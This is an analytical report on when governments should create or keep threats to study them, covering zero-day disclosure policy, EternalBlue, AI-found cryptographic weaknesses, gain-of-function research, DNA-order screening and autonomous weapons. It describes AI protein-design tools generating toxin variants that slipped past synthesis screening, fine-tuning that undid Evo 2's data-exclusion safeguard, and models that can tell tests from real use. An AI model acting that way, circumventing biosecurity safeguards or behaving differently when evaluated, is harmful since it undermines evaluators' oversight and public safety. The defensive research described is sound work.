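The United States created the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 to make these decisions. The fullest account is *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter, Zero Day. The government kept the process secret until 2014, when researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. Bloomberg News reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs much of America's electronic spying, had known of Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied this and revealed the VEP to show that the government leaned toward disclosure. But until 2013, only the NSA had reviewed the flaws it held, using its own internal procedure.

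A board of agencies makes the decisions. Some, such as the CIA and US Cyber Command, want to use flaws, while others, such as the Department of Homeland Security, mainly want them fixed. Under the 2010 charter, the agency that finds a flaw describes it and recommends keeping or disclosing it. The others have five days to say how either choice would affect their work, and the board votes if they can't agree. The board can also disclose a flaw only to selected organizations, or limit how agencies use it. It reconsiders each kept flaw every year, or within one business day if agencies learn that criminals or foreign states are exploiting it.

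A revised charter from 2017 put the National Security Council in charge. Under the charter, the board must prioritize the public's interest and the security of critical systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can estimate the risk well. Even a software maker often doesn't know which medical devices or banking machines contain its code.

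The VEP also has large exceptions. Agencies don't have to submit flaws that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or got from a foreign government under a similar understanding. Sellers usually want such an agreement so they can sell the same flaw to other customers. The exception therefore covers flaws that others are especially likely to have.

The government long said that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, but it gave no numbers until ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. If the 29 were 90% of that year's new submissions, the board kept about three. The true number is secret, and it wouldn't include the exempt flaws. ODNI also doesn't know how many of the 39 have been patched, because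 the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

Congress has put only the reporting requirement into law, so a president can change the rest of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) as long as the intelligence committees hear about it. In early 2025 Jason Healey, a former government cybersecurity strategist, warned that the Trump administration might make secrecy the default. In September 2026, he and Michael Daniel, who had been President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, argued in *After the Flood* that the number of flaws AI is finding demands changes to the VEP.

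### How often others find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), analyzed a rare dataset of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. It estimates that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average after someone first finds the flaw. A quarter last less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. Outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year.

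*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates in a different kind of data, flaws that people had reported to software makers. Of the more than 2,600 flaws it examined, 12.7% had been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android phone system. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the first report.

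The overall rate is lower than the 15–20% in the paper's first version. Soon after publishing that version, Herr and Schneier (2017) used *What You See Is What You Get* to acknowledge two mistakes in it. The revised version left out repeat reports from the same person and duplicates that Google's testing software had generated.

The two studies' results differ mostly because they measure different things. The flaws in the RAND study came from skilled professionals who turned them into working exploits and kept them secret. Many of the flaws in the Harvard study were probably easier to find, and the people looking for them often had the same incentive, a reward from the software's maker. RAND's rate also covers one year, while Harvard's is the share of flaws with more than one finder over the full period of its data.

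Both methods can miss discoveries. RAND could count a flaw as found only after somebody disclosed it, so its figure would leave out a foreign agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. The Harvard data mostly stop recording new finders once a flaw is fixed, whereas a flaw that an agency keeps secret remains for others to find. However, many people who rediscover a flaw report it and so do no damage. Neither study measures *p* directly, and *p* also includes theft.

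In the example with a 10% threshold, RAND's figure would justify keeping the flaw and the Harvard figure would not. But even a low annual rate adds up over several years or across a stockpile. The table's calculations assume that each annual rate is constant and applies to each flaw independently, and the 30% rate is invented for comparison.

| Annual chance that others find a given flaw | Chance that they find it within five years | Chance that they find at least one of 20 flaws within a year |
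|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 69% |
| 12.7% | 49% | 93% |
| 30% | 83% | Over 99% |

In Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, RAND's Lillian Ablon says she thinks the choice between disclosing a flaw and keeping it secret depends on whether the adversary knows about it. If the adversary does, disclosure lets people protect themselves. If not, disclosure gives up an advantage while the adversary keeps its own secret flaws. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a government rarely knows which flaws its rivals have.

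### EternalBlue

The best-known failure of secrecy was the theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files over a network. The exploit let an attacker run code on another computer without a password, so malware that used it could spread without anyone opening an attachment. The NSA reportedly used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw.

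In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. One of the stolen tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on March 14, 2017, reportedly after the NSA warned it, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

WannaCry, a program that encrypted victims' files and demanded payment, used the exploit to spread on May 12. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the trusts that run England's public health services. The British health department estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million, and estimates of the worldwide damage went as high as $4 billion. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

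On June 27 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread from Ukraine to international companies, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Dark Reading (2017) described the revised VEP charter, which the White House published that November, as a response to calls for openness after the Shadow Brokers leak.

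EternalBlue shows that a flaw can do enormous damage even if nobody rediscovers it. The thieves got a working exploit, so later attackers didn't have to find the flaw or learn how to use it. Studies of rediscovery leave this risk out, so an agency that sets *p* equal to RAND's 5.7% assumes that nobody will steal its exploits.

The case is weaker evidence that the NSA should have disclosed the flaw at once. A patch was available for most versions of Windows almost two months before WannaCry, and the worst-hit organizations had not installed it. Earlier disclosure would have given them years instead of weeks to install it, but some would still have been running old systems. NotPetya also used passwords it stole from infected machines to reach patched computers. Nobody outside the government can weigh the damage against the intelligence EternalBlue produced.

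Herr and colleagues used the leak to estimate a rough rediscovery rate of 20%, since someone else had already found and used one of its five serious flaws. They warned against relying on this figure because nobody knows how well those five flaws represent the NSA's whole stock.

### When many parties run similar models

The 2017 figures come from a time when people did most of the searching. AI should make rediscovery more common because it lets more parties search for flaws, and they may use similar models. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected automated tools to find the same flaws more often than human experts do.

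An agency that uses an AI model to find a flaw also learns that such a model can find it. Suppose that half the flaws in a program are easy for a certain model, which has an 80% chance of finding each one in a single search, and that half are hard, with a 2% chance each. A search then has a 41% chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw. But a flaw that one search has found is almost certainly an easy one, so a second search with the same model has about a 78% chance of finding it. The agency can't draw the same conclusion about a flaw that took a brilliant human years to find.

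A flaw going undiscovered for ten years is also less reassuring than it used to be. It was once some evidence that the flaw was hard to find, but since Mythos Preview began finding flaws in decades-old code, it shows mainly that the flaw was hard for people to find.

Data from 2026 show that software makers are finding many more of the flaws an agency might want to keep. In a ProPublica article that Techdirt republished in August, Renee Dudley and Doris Burke report that Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in Microsoft's SharePoint collaboration software in April. An agency that held a SharePoint exploit that spring had a fair chance of losing it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast flaws are discovered and exploited. The flaws that AI finds are also more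 likely to let an attacker run code remotely, as EternalBlue did.

These are counts of discoveries, so they don't measure how often two parties find the same flaw. The early attack on PHP2Shell may not have been an independent discovery either, because the attacker could have stolen the details. Researchers could measure the overlap directly by having several teams run different models on the same code and compare their findings. The VEP board could help by publishing why it changed its mind about those ten flaws in 2023, since it may have learned that someone else was exploiting them.

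AI also makes a kept flaw easier to replace. RAND found that people took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and models can now do this much faster. An agency that can find a new flaw when it needs one gives up less by disclosing an old one. However, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce the total supply of usable flaws. Agencies might then be less willing to disclose the ones they still had.

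The strongest remaining case for secrecy is a flaw that only the newest models can find. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, so most attackers might not be able to find such a flaw for that long. But the VEP normally reviews a secret flaw only once a year, which could leave it unpatched for months after open-weight models can find it.

The NSA has had one of these models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported in June that some of the agency's staff had lost access to it. We can't tell from this whether they had been using it to find flaws, or what they did with any they found.

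The US government is asking companies to share more of the software flaws they find. It has set up Gold Eagle, a voluntary clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts consider the government's promises overblown but think the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. Companies will have less reason to take part if they suspect that the government might keep some of those flaws secret for its own use.

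### Weaknesses in cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both had been testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

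The government had already issued two notices on December 2, which the Rupture Brief compares in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Three agencies, including the NSA, said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information in a separate notice. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how officials and the companies coordinated their statements after the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

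In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which explained new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave nobody a way to attack one.

There is a good case for withholding the newer methods. A software maker can often patch a flaw within weeks, but replacing a cryptographic algorithm across the internet usually takes years, and attackers could use published methods throughout that time. The companies have instead announced that the weaknesses exist and urged everyone to move to the US government's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The announcement warns defenders without revealing the methods, but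 it is vague. Bitcoin owners, for instance, still don't know whether the mathematics behind its signatures is affected.

Rivals can also learn from the announcement that there are weaknesses to find. The companies point out that laboratories outside the United States are doing research too, which suggests that they expect others to make similar discoveries. If both companies found the same weaknesses, that would be a striking example of AI rediscovery, but they don't say whether they did.

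It isn't clear whether the government put the findings through the VEP. The 2010 charter covers flaws that come from agencies, their contractors and foreign partners. A private company that volunteers a discovery doesn't obviously fit any of these. The NSA has competing interests, because it both protects American secrets and breaks other countries' codes. Its public call for a faster switch is evidence against a plan to keep the weaknesses for espionage, since the switch will make them useless against new messages. But if the weaknesses affect encryption and not just signatures, anyone who has the methods may still be able to read messages recorded before the switch.

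## Making biological threats in order to prepare for them

A biologist who wants to know whether a vaccine would stop a more dangerous strain of a disease may have to make that strain first, whereas a software flaw exists before anyone looks for it. Making such strains is the most disputed kind of threat characterization because it leaves the laboratory with a danger that did not exist before. The public benefits only if someone uses the results to develop a vaccine, a drug or a detector.

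Other kinds of biodefense research create no new organism. *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* (Enemark, 2006) mentions computer simulations of a smallpox attack, which sharpened the debate over whether to vaccinate everybody or only selected groups. But one of the scientists involved said the simulations would be a "terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands.

### What the law permits

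The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but not dangerous microbes themselves. The first paragraph of Article I forbids member states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify both the type and the amount. The second paragraph forbids weapons, equipment and means of delivery "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes".

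Under the first paragraph, two laboratories could grow the same bacteria by the same method and only one might be breaking the law, because their purposes differ. A state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Quantity is a sign of purpose, but an unreliable one, because a vaccine factory may also need to grow large amounts of a pathogen.

Article I doesn't mention research, and American officials have taken different positions on which research is acceptable. A 1969 White House memorandum allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents if it was necessary to work out defenses. In 1989 the commander of the US Army's infectious disease institute told the Senate that the Convention prohibited research to make microbes more virulent, more stable or easier to spread. He also called it "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test treatments.

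This view lost support after the anthrax letters of 2001. Federal spending on biodefense rose from $414 million in fiscal 2001 to $7.6 billion in fiscal 2005, and some of it went to a new center for threat characterization at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2004 the center's deputy director summarized its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark points out that a weapons program could use the same list.

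### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. Almost everything the public knows about them comes from the three journalists who wrote the article. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, identifies the agencies that ran the projects.

From 1997 to 2000, the CIA's Project Clear Vision built and tested a small bomb for spreading bacteria, based on a Soviet design. The testers filled it with harmless substitutes and measured how well it worked in different conditions. Some government lawyers thought this was legal because nobody intended to attack anyone. Other officials replied that a weapon is by definition meant to do harm.

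Enemark agrees with the second group. The exception for protective purposes appears only in the first paragraph of Article I, which covers agents. The second paragraph depends on what a device is designed to do, regardless of its owner's purpose. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American negotiators, also said that the Convention was never meant to allow delivery devices for defense. American criminal law does exempt delivery systems made for protective purposes, which may be why officials thought the project was lawful.

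In 1999 and 2000, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency ran Project Bacchus to find out whether terrorists could build an anthrax factory from commercial equipment without any government noticing. The agency built a working plant and produced harmless bacteria in it. Defenders can say that the project made no dangerous agent and investigated a real gap in surveillance. Enemark considers its legality doubtful because the United States had assembled everything a weapons maker needs except a dangerous pathogen.

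The Defense Intelligence Agency's Project Jefferson set out to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal in 1997. The strain could overcome Russia's standard vaccine. The agency planned to make a gram or less, and Enemark thinks the protective exception probably covers the project, because it was meant to develop countermeasures against a known threat.

The United States had not listed any of the three projects in the declarations that members of the Convention exchange to reassure one another. Secrecy made the projects look worse than they may have been. When a program's legality depends on its purpose, other countries can judge it only by what its government tells them and what they can see of the work.

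### Known threats and imagined ones

Jefferson addressed a specific question about a strain that a rival had already made, but later American work was based on less evidence of a threat. In 2003 a government-funded team at Saint Louis University repeated a published experiment that had made mousepox deadlier, and showed that a combination of antiviral drugs could protect mice from the altered virus. The team then made the same change to cowpox, which can infect people, reportedly to learn how easily someone could do this to smallpox.

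The mousepox work is a fair example of threat characterization leading to a possible treatment. The cowpox work is harder to defend. The historian Susan Wright argued that making such an organism has no reasonable justification without evidence that anyone else has one, and that it arguably crosses from defense into offense.

The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker objected on practical grounds that defenders tend to assume an enemy would solve a technical problem as they would, which he called mirror-imaging. There are so many ways to alter a microbe that preparing for one is of little use without extraordinarily good intelligence about the enemy. Enemark adds that a country could end up in an arms race with itself, making threats and then defenses against them for as long as its planners could think of new threats.

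Supporters can also point to poor intelligence, and this is their best reply. The Soviet Union hid its weapons program inside what looked like a pharmaceutical company, so a defender who waits for proof of a particular threat may not get it until there is an epidemic. This is a good reason to prepare for more than the threats one can confirm, but it doesn't solve Tucker's problem of choosing which unconfirmed threats to make.

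### The bird flu experiments

The best-known dispute is about civilian research. H5N1 bird flu has killed around half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between people. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altered versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as substitutes for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both studies. Scientists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives an organism a new or stronger ability. The term also covers a lot of harmless biology, but most of the controversy is about pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

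A federal advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without some of the details. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how officials called the board back in early 2012 to choose between full publication and none. Senior health officials argued for publication, and the board voted for it. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, found the public health argument compelling but recalled wondering afterward what would happen if he was wrong.

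The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out the case for the research. Viruses mutate constantly, and their mutations can make vaccines stop working. If scientists know which changes would make a virus more dangerous, health agencies can watch for those changes in animals and start developing a vaccine early. Kawaoka said his work had already shown why countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

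Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, doubted that the results would carry over to nature. He had noticed that a mutation which crippled a flu virus in the laboratory later helped a related virus spread around the world, because the rest of the virus had changed. A list of warning signs from one strain could therefore mislead people watching another. Flu also evolves so fast that findings may be out of date by the time they are published. Lipsitch argued that safer experiments could answer most of the same questions, but Kawaoka disagreed.

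Critics also objected that an infected laboratory worker could start the pandemic the research was meant to prevent, and that the published papers could serve as instructions. Supporters thought critics had overstated the chance of an accident. The virologist Vincent Racaniello also argued that nobody can predict which research will be useful. That is true of most science, but it is a weak defense of the few experiments that could kill millions, since the same money could pay for other research with unpredictable benefits.

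Fifteen years later, the benefits are still disputed. *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that such work had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and spread. It found broad agreement that the work poses risks, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. The evidence was fairly thin. GAO found only 11 relevant articles and similar sources from 2019 to 2024, seven of them commentaries, and supplemented them with official reports and eight interviews.

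### From a pause to a ban

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for experiments expected to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. According to a brief from the Congressional Research Service (2025), the pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later got exemptions. Virologists complained that the pause also delayed low-risk work.

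The government lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with a review of each risky proposal before funding. The review could be very slow. Undark describes a team that had put naturally occurring mutations into a weakened early version of the virus that causes Covid-19. In February 2022, the team applied for funding to study why those mutations helped the virus spread. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

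The Biden administration wrote a stricter policy, due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, and NIH suspended funding for the riskiest projects that June. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines by seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one. The ban applies if a project seeks such an outcome, achieves it or runs a substantial risk of it, and if the result could seriously harm society. Research that only might produce such an outcome needs approval from an independent review body.

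The new policy's test is mainly about what an agent would be able to do, whereas Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention is mainly about why a laboratory is making it. Project Jefferson aimed at one of the seven outcomes, so the policy might have prohibited it despite its good purpose. However, the policy also says it will not prohibit the development of countermeasures against biological weapons, and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh that benefit against the possible harm. How much the policy forbids will depend on how agencies interpret those two provisions.

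For this reason, scientists disagreed about the policy. CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's successor organization, ASM, as saying that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter control, said the policy could in practice range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Funding agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance.

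The ban covers only federally funded work. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, including using software to design new biological agents, unless the research involves a country or organization that the government considers a concern. The rules apply once somebody plans to make an agent designed this way. Researchers can therefore still study what AI can do in biology, which often doesn't require making anything dangerous.

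### Testing the screening of DNA orders

The clearest recent success for threat characterization took place almost entirely on computers. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests with software that looks mainly for similarity to a list of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wondered whether AI could rewrite a toxin so that it no longer resembled anything on the list but might still work.

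Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to rewording a sentence while keeping its meaning. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available protein-design tools to design thousands of variants of the toxin ricin on a computer, without making any of them. The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that virtually all of the sequences passed when they were tested on DNA companies' screening systems. The full study covered more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins.

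Microsoft calls the gap a biological zero-day, and the team handled it much as security researchers handle one in software. They told the companies and the makers of the screening software in confidence, and worked with them to write and install patches before publishing. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, preprint, December 2024) reports that the updated tools caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated more likely to work. Some of the tools had been much better than others before the update. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the discovery.

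According to The Tech, *Science* first rejected the paper because it left out too much for others to reproduce the work. The solution was tiered access, which the journal had not used before. The paper is public, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and code. Researchers who want them have to say who they are and what they plan to do. Officials had ruled out this kind of compromise for the bird flu papers in 2012. Here it seems to have done little harm to research.

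The study couldn't show how serious the gap had been, because nobody had tested whether the rewritten proteins worked. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues, 2025) later tested this with harmless proteins and found that a rewritten protein could have the right predicted shape and still not work. The design tools could not reliably rewrite a protein so that it both worked and escaped detection.

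That reassuring finding concerns tools in common use in early 2024, according to a revised summary of *Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, and protein design has improved since. AI had also already produced some working proteins that differ greatly from natural ones. One example in *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025) is esmGFP, which glows as intended. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre says that predicting which entirely new proteins might be dangerous is a significant challenge, since screening software mostly compares orders with known proteins.

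Wittmann and colleagues avoided the main objections to the bird flu work. They tested a defense rather than making a disease more dangerous, so nothing could escape from a laboratory. The defense was software that a small group of companies could update. Testing vaccines against new viruses carries a risk of escape, and a vaccine is harder to update than software.

### Leaving viruses out of the training data

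Some developers of biological AI models have tried to prevent dangerous abilities by withholding training data. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, trained its model Evo 2 on DNA from across the living world but left out viruses that infect people, other animals and plants. Its researchers found that the model then performed poorly on those viruses.

But Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can train it further. In 2025 James Black and colleagues tested the safeguard by training the model on some of the kind of data that had been left out. Its predictions improved even for human viruses they had not shown it. They measured only how well the model predicted sequences, which is far from designing a working virus, but the result suggests that leaving out data is more likely to delay a capable user than to stop one.

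Kyle O'Brien and colleagues had more success that year with language models. They removed texts about biological threats from the training data, and the models still lacked this knowledge after far more retraining than it took to undo other safeguards. However, the models could use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training is more likely to work in biology than in hacking, where Claude Opus 5 improved without training on cyber tasks. Hacking relies heavily on general programming skill, while work with pathogens depends more on specific facts and lab practice. But a model that is good enough at general biology may be able to work out some of what its developers left out.

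A model trained without data on human viruses also can't help defenders predict which new variants will escape a vaccine. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes another safeguard, which is to screen what users ask a protein-design tool to work on. This keeps the model useful to vaccine researchers, but it works only while the developer controls access, because anyone running a private copy can remove the screen.

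### Testing general models for biological risk

General models such as chatbots learn biology along with other subjects, so developers have to find out how much these models could help a would-be attacker. None of the typical tests requires a pathogen. Developers ask a model questions about practical laboratory problems, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, and compare how well people do with and without it.

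The results of these tests are hard to interpret, though. Companies added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that models gave novices meaningful help, but the results didn't show that models did. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models can now more often tell a test from real use, so a test can miss a dangerous ability.

The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks resembling steps in work with viruses. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it does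 show that high scores on written questions don't translate directly into laboratory skill.

Developers can repeat such trials as models improve. The trials are also a form of threat characterization, and they provide the information needed to decide on safeguards with far less risk than making a biological agent.

### Vaccines and patches

When WordPress released its emergency patch in July 2026, a website that updated automatically could be safe within hours. Vaccines take far longer. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental vaccine in March. American regulators authorized a vaccine in December, eleven months after the sequence was published. That was faster than any previous vaccine, but billions of people still had to wait for their first dose.

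A programmer can also rewrite faulty code or switch off the service that contains it, but nobody can redesign the human immune system, and people have to keep breathing while a fix is developed. Vaccines are given to healthy people, so they need careful testing even when the design takes days.

Supporters of threat characterization can argue that if protection takes a year, defenders gain a great deal by starting before an attack. But the delay also makes publication more dangerous, because an attacker who learns from an experiment may have many months before a vaccine exists. The subject of the early work also matters. Covid-19 vaccines came quickly partly because researchers had already studied the related viruses behind SARS and MERS, both of which had caused natural outbreaks. They did not need to guess the exact virus or make it in advance.

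An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a laboratory makes an enhanced virus to develop a vaccine against it. Over the next ten years there is a 1% chance of an attack with an engineered virus, a 10% chance that the vaccine would work against the one used, and a 50% chance that it would reach people in time. If it would then save a million lives, the expected benefit is

$$0.01 \times 0.10 \times 0.50 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 500 \text{ lives}$$

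If an escape or theft of the laboratory's virus would kill a million people, the benefit would be outweighed if the chance of either over the ten years were more than 1 in 2,000.

Project Jefferson does better on these terms because it concerned a strain that a rival had already made. If that raised the chance of a match from 10% to 80%, the expected benefit would be 4,000 lives and the tolerable risk 1 in 250. Anthrax also rarely spreads between people, so an escape would probably kill far fewer than a million. Supporters of the bird flu research can adjust the estimate for a different reason, which is that the same virus might arise naturally, so the vaccine could be useful even without an attack. If this raised the 1% to 5%, the expected benefit would be 2,500 lives and the tolerable risk 1 in 400.

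The figure for a match is the hardest to defend. An attacker who knows which vaccines a country has can choose something else, and a country can hardly vaccinate its population in secret. Pushing an attacker toward a second choice has some value, but less than the protection the vaccine seems to offer. The argument for making a threat is stronger when the same threat could arise naturally, because no one selects natural viruses to avoid our vaccines. Even then, supporters have to show that making the virus would produce a better or earlier vaccine than studying the strains already in circulation, and GAO found no agreement on that point.

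## Autonomous weapons and answering in kind

Armed forces usually say they want offensive AI because they may have to fight an opponent who has it, whereas laboratories make dangerous viruses to learn from them. One version of the armed forces' argument is that only an autonomous weapon can stop another in battle. A second, based on deterrence, is that an opponent will attack unless it fears retaliation with a similar weapon.

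### What makes a weapon autonomous

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on who chooses the target, not on how well the weapon flies. A cruise missile may steer itself for hundreds of miles, but it isn't autonomous in this sense because a person decided what it would hit. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it recognizes is autonomous.

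| System | Who picks the target | Who decides to strike | Who steers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | A person | A person | A person |
| Drone that locks on to a chosen target | A person | A person | The machine |
| Targeting software | The machine suggests, a person picks | A person | Depends on the weapon |
| Supervised interceptor | The machine | The machine, but a person can stop it | The machine |
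| Fully autonomous attack drone | The machine | The machine | The machine |

Autonomous weapons in the directive's sense are not new. The Phalanx gun, which US Navy ships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. The term "autonomous weapon" still has no agreed meaning, which Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls a critical gap now that the Pentagon is putting AI into more weapons.

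The Maven Smart System is targeting software made by Palantir. During the American and Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, it combined radar, satellite and drone imagery with intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and proposed routes and munitions. People still approved the strikes, but an officer who has to approve a hundred targets in an hour has 36 seconds for each, and approval at that speed may mean little.

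### The case for matching

Speed is the oldest reason for letting a weapon fire by itself. A missile flying just above the waves at close to the speed of sound comes over a ship's horizon about 90 seconds before it hits. A crew can decide how to respond to one missile in that time, but could hardly do so for twenty.

Swarms raise a similar problem of numbers. If λ targets arrive each minute and each takes up a person for *s* minutes, the defender needs about this many people on duty:

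$$n = \lambda s$$

Suppose that 60 drones arrive every minute. If defenders send a remotely piloted drone after each one and a chase lasts ten minutes, they need 600 pilots. If the interceptors fly themselves and a person spends 20 seconds approving each target, they need 20 people. Removing the approval step would save only those 20. The need for fewer people is therefore a strong argument for automating the flying, but a weaker one for automating the decision to strike.

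The third reason is that an enemy can make a remotely piloted drone useless by jamming its radio link. A weapon that chooses its own targets doesn't need the link, but less drastic solutions exist. A pilot can pick the target while the link still works and let the drone finish the attack. Both armies in Ukraine have also flown drones controlled through a thin trailing optical fiber, which radio jamming can't affect.

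### The evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested these arguments more thoroughly than any other. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drone attacks that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army uses an average of 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven. Most of this gain came from software that takes over after a pilot has chosen the target and guides the drone over the last stretch, where jamming is worst.

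Letting the software choose targets has worked less well. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. All the companies interviewed for the article left the final strike to a person. In November, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that even activists campaigning against such weapons say drones that strike independently have not been widely used.

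Ukraine's most urgent problem has been defending against Russian long-range drones. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched 810 drones and decoys, and the Ukrainian air force said it stopped 747 of them, or 92%. Ukraine used guns, missiles, jamming and interceptor drones. A Russian attack drone costs perhaps $35,000, while a missile for the American Patriot air defense system costs about $4 million. An interceptor drone costs a few thousand dollars. If one costs $3,000 and hits half the time, defenders spend an average of $6,000 for each drone they bring down, much less than the cost of an attack drone.

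In 2025 pilots flew most of these interceptors using a camera feed, though manufacturers were adding software to complete the chase. Interceptors are a much better candidate for full autonomy than attack drones, because the drones they target are fairly easy to recognize against an empty sky and have nobody aboard. Mistakes are still possible. In 2003, American Patriot batteries that relied heavily on automation shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, killing three people.

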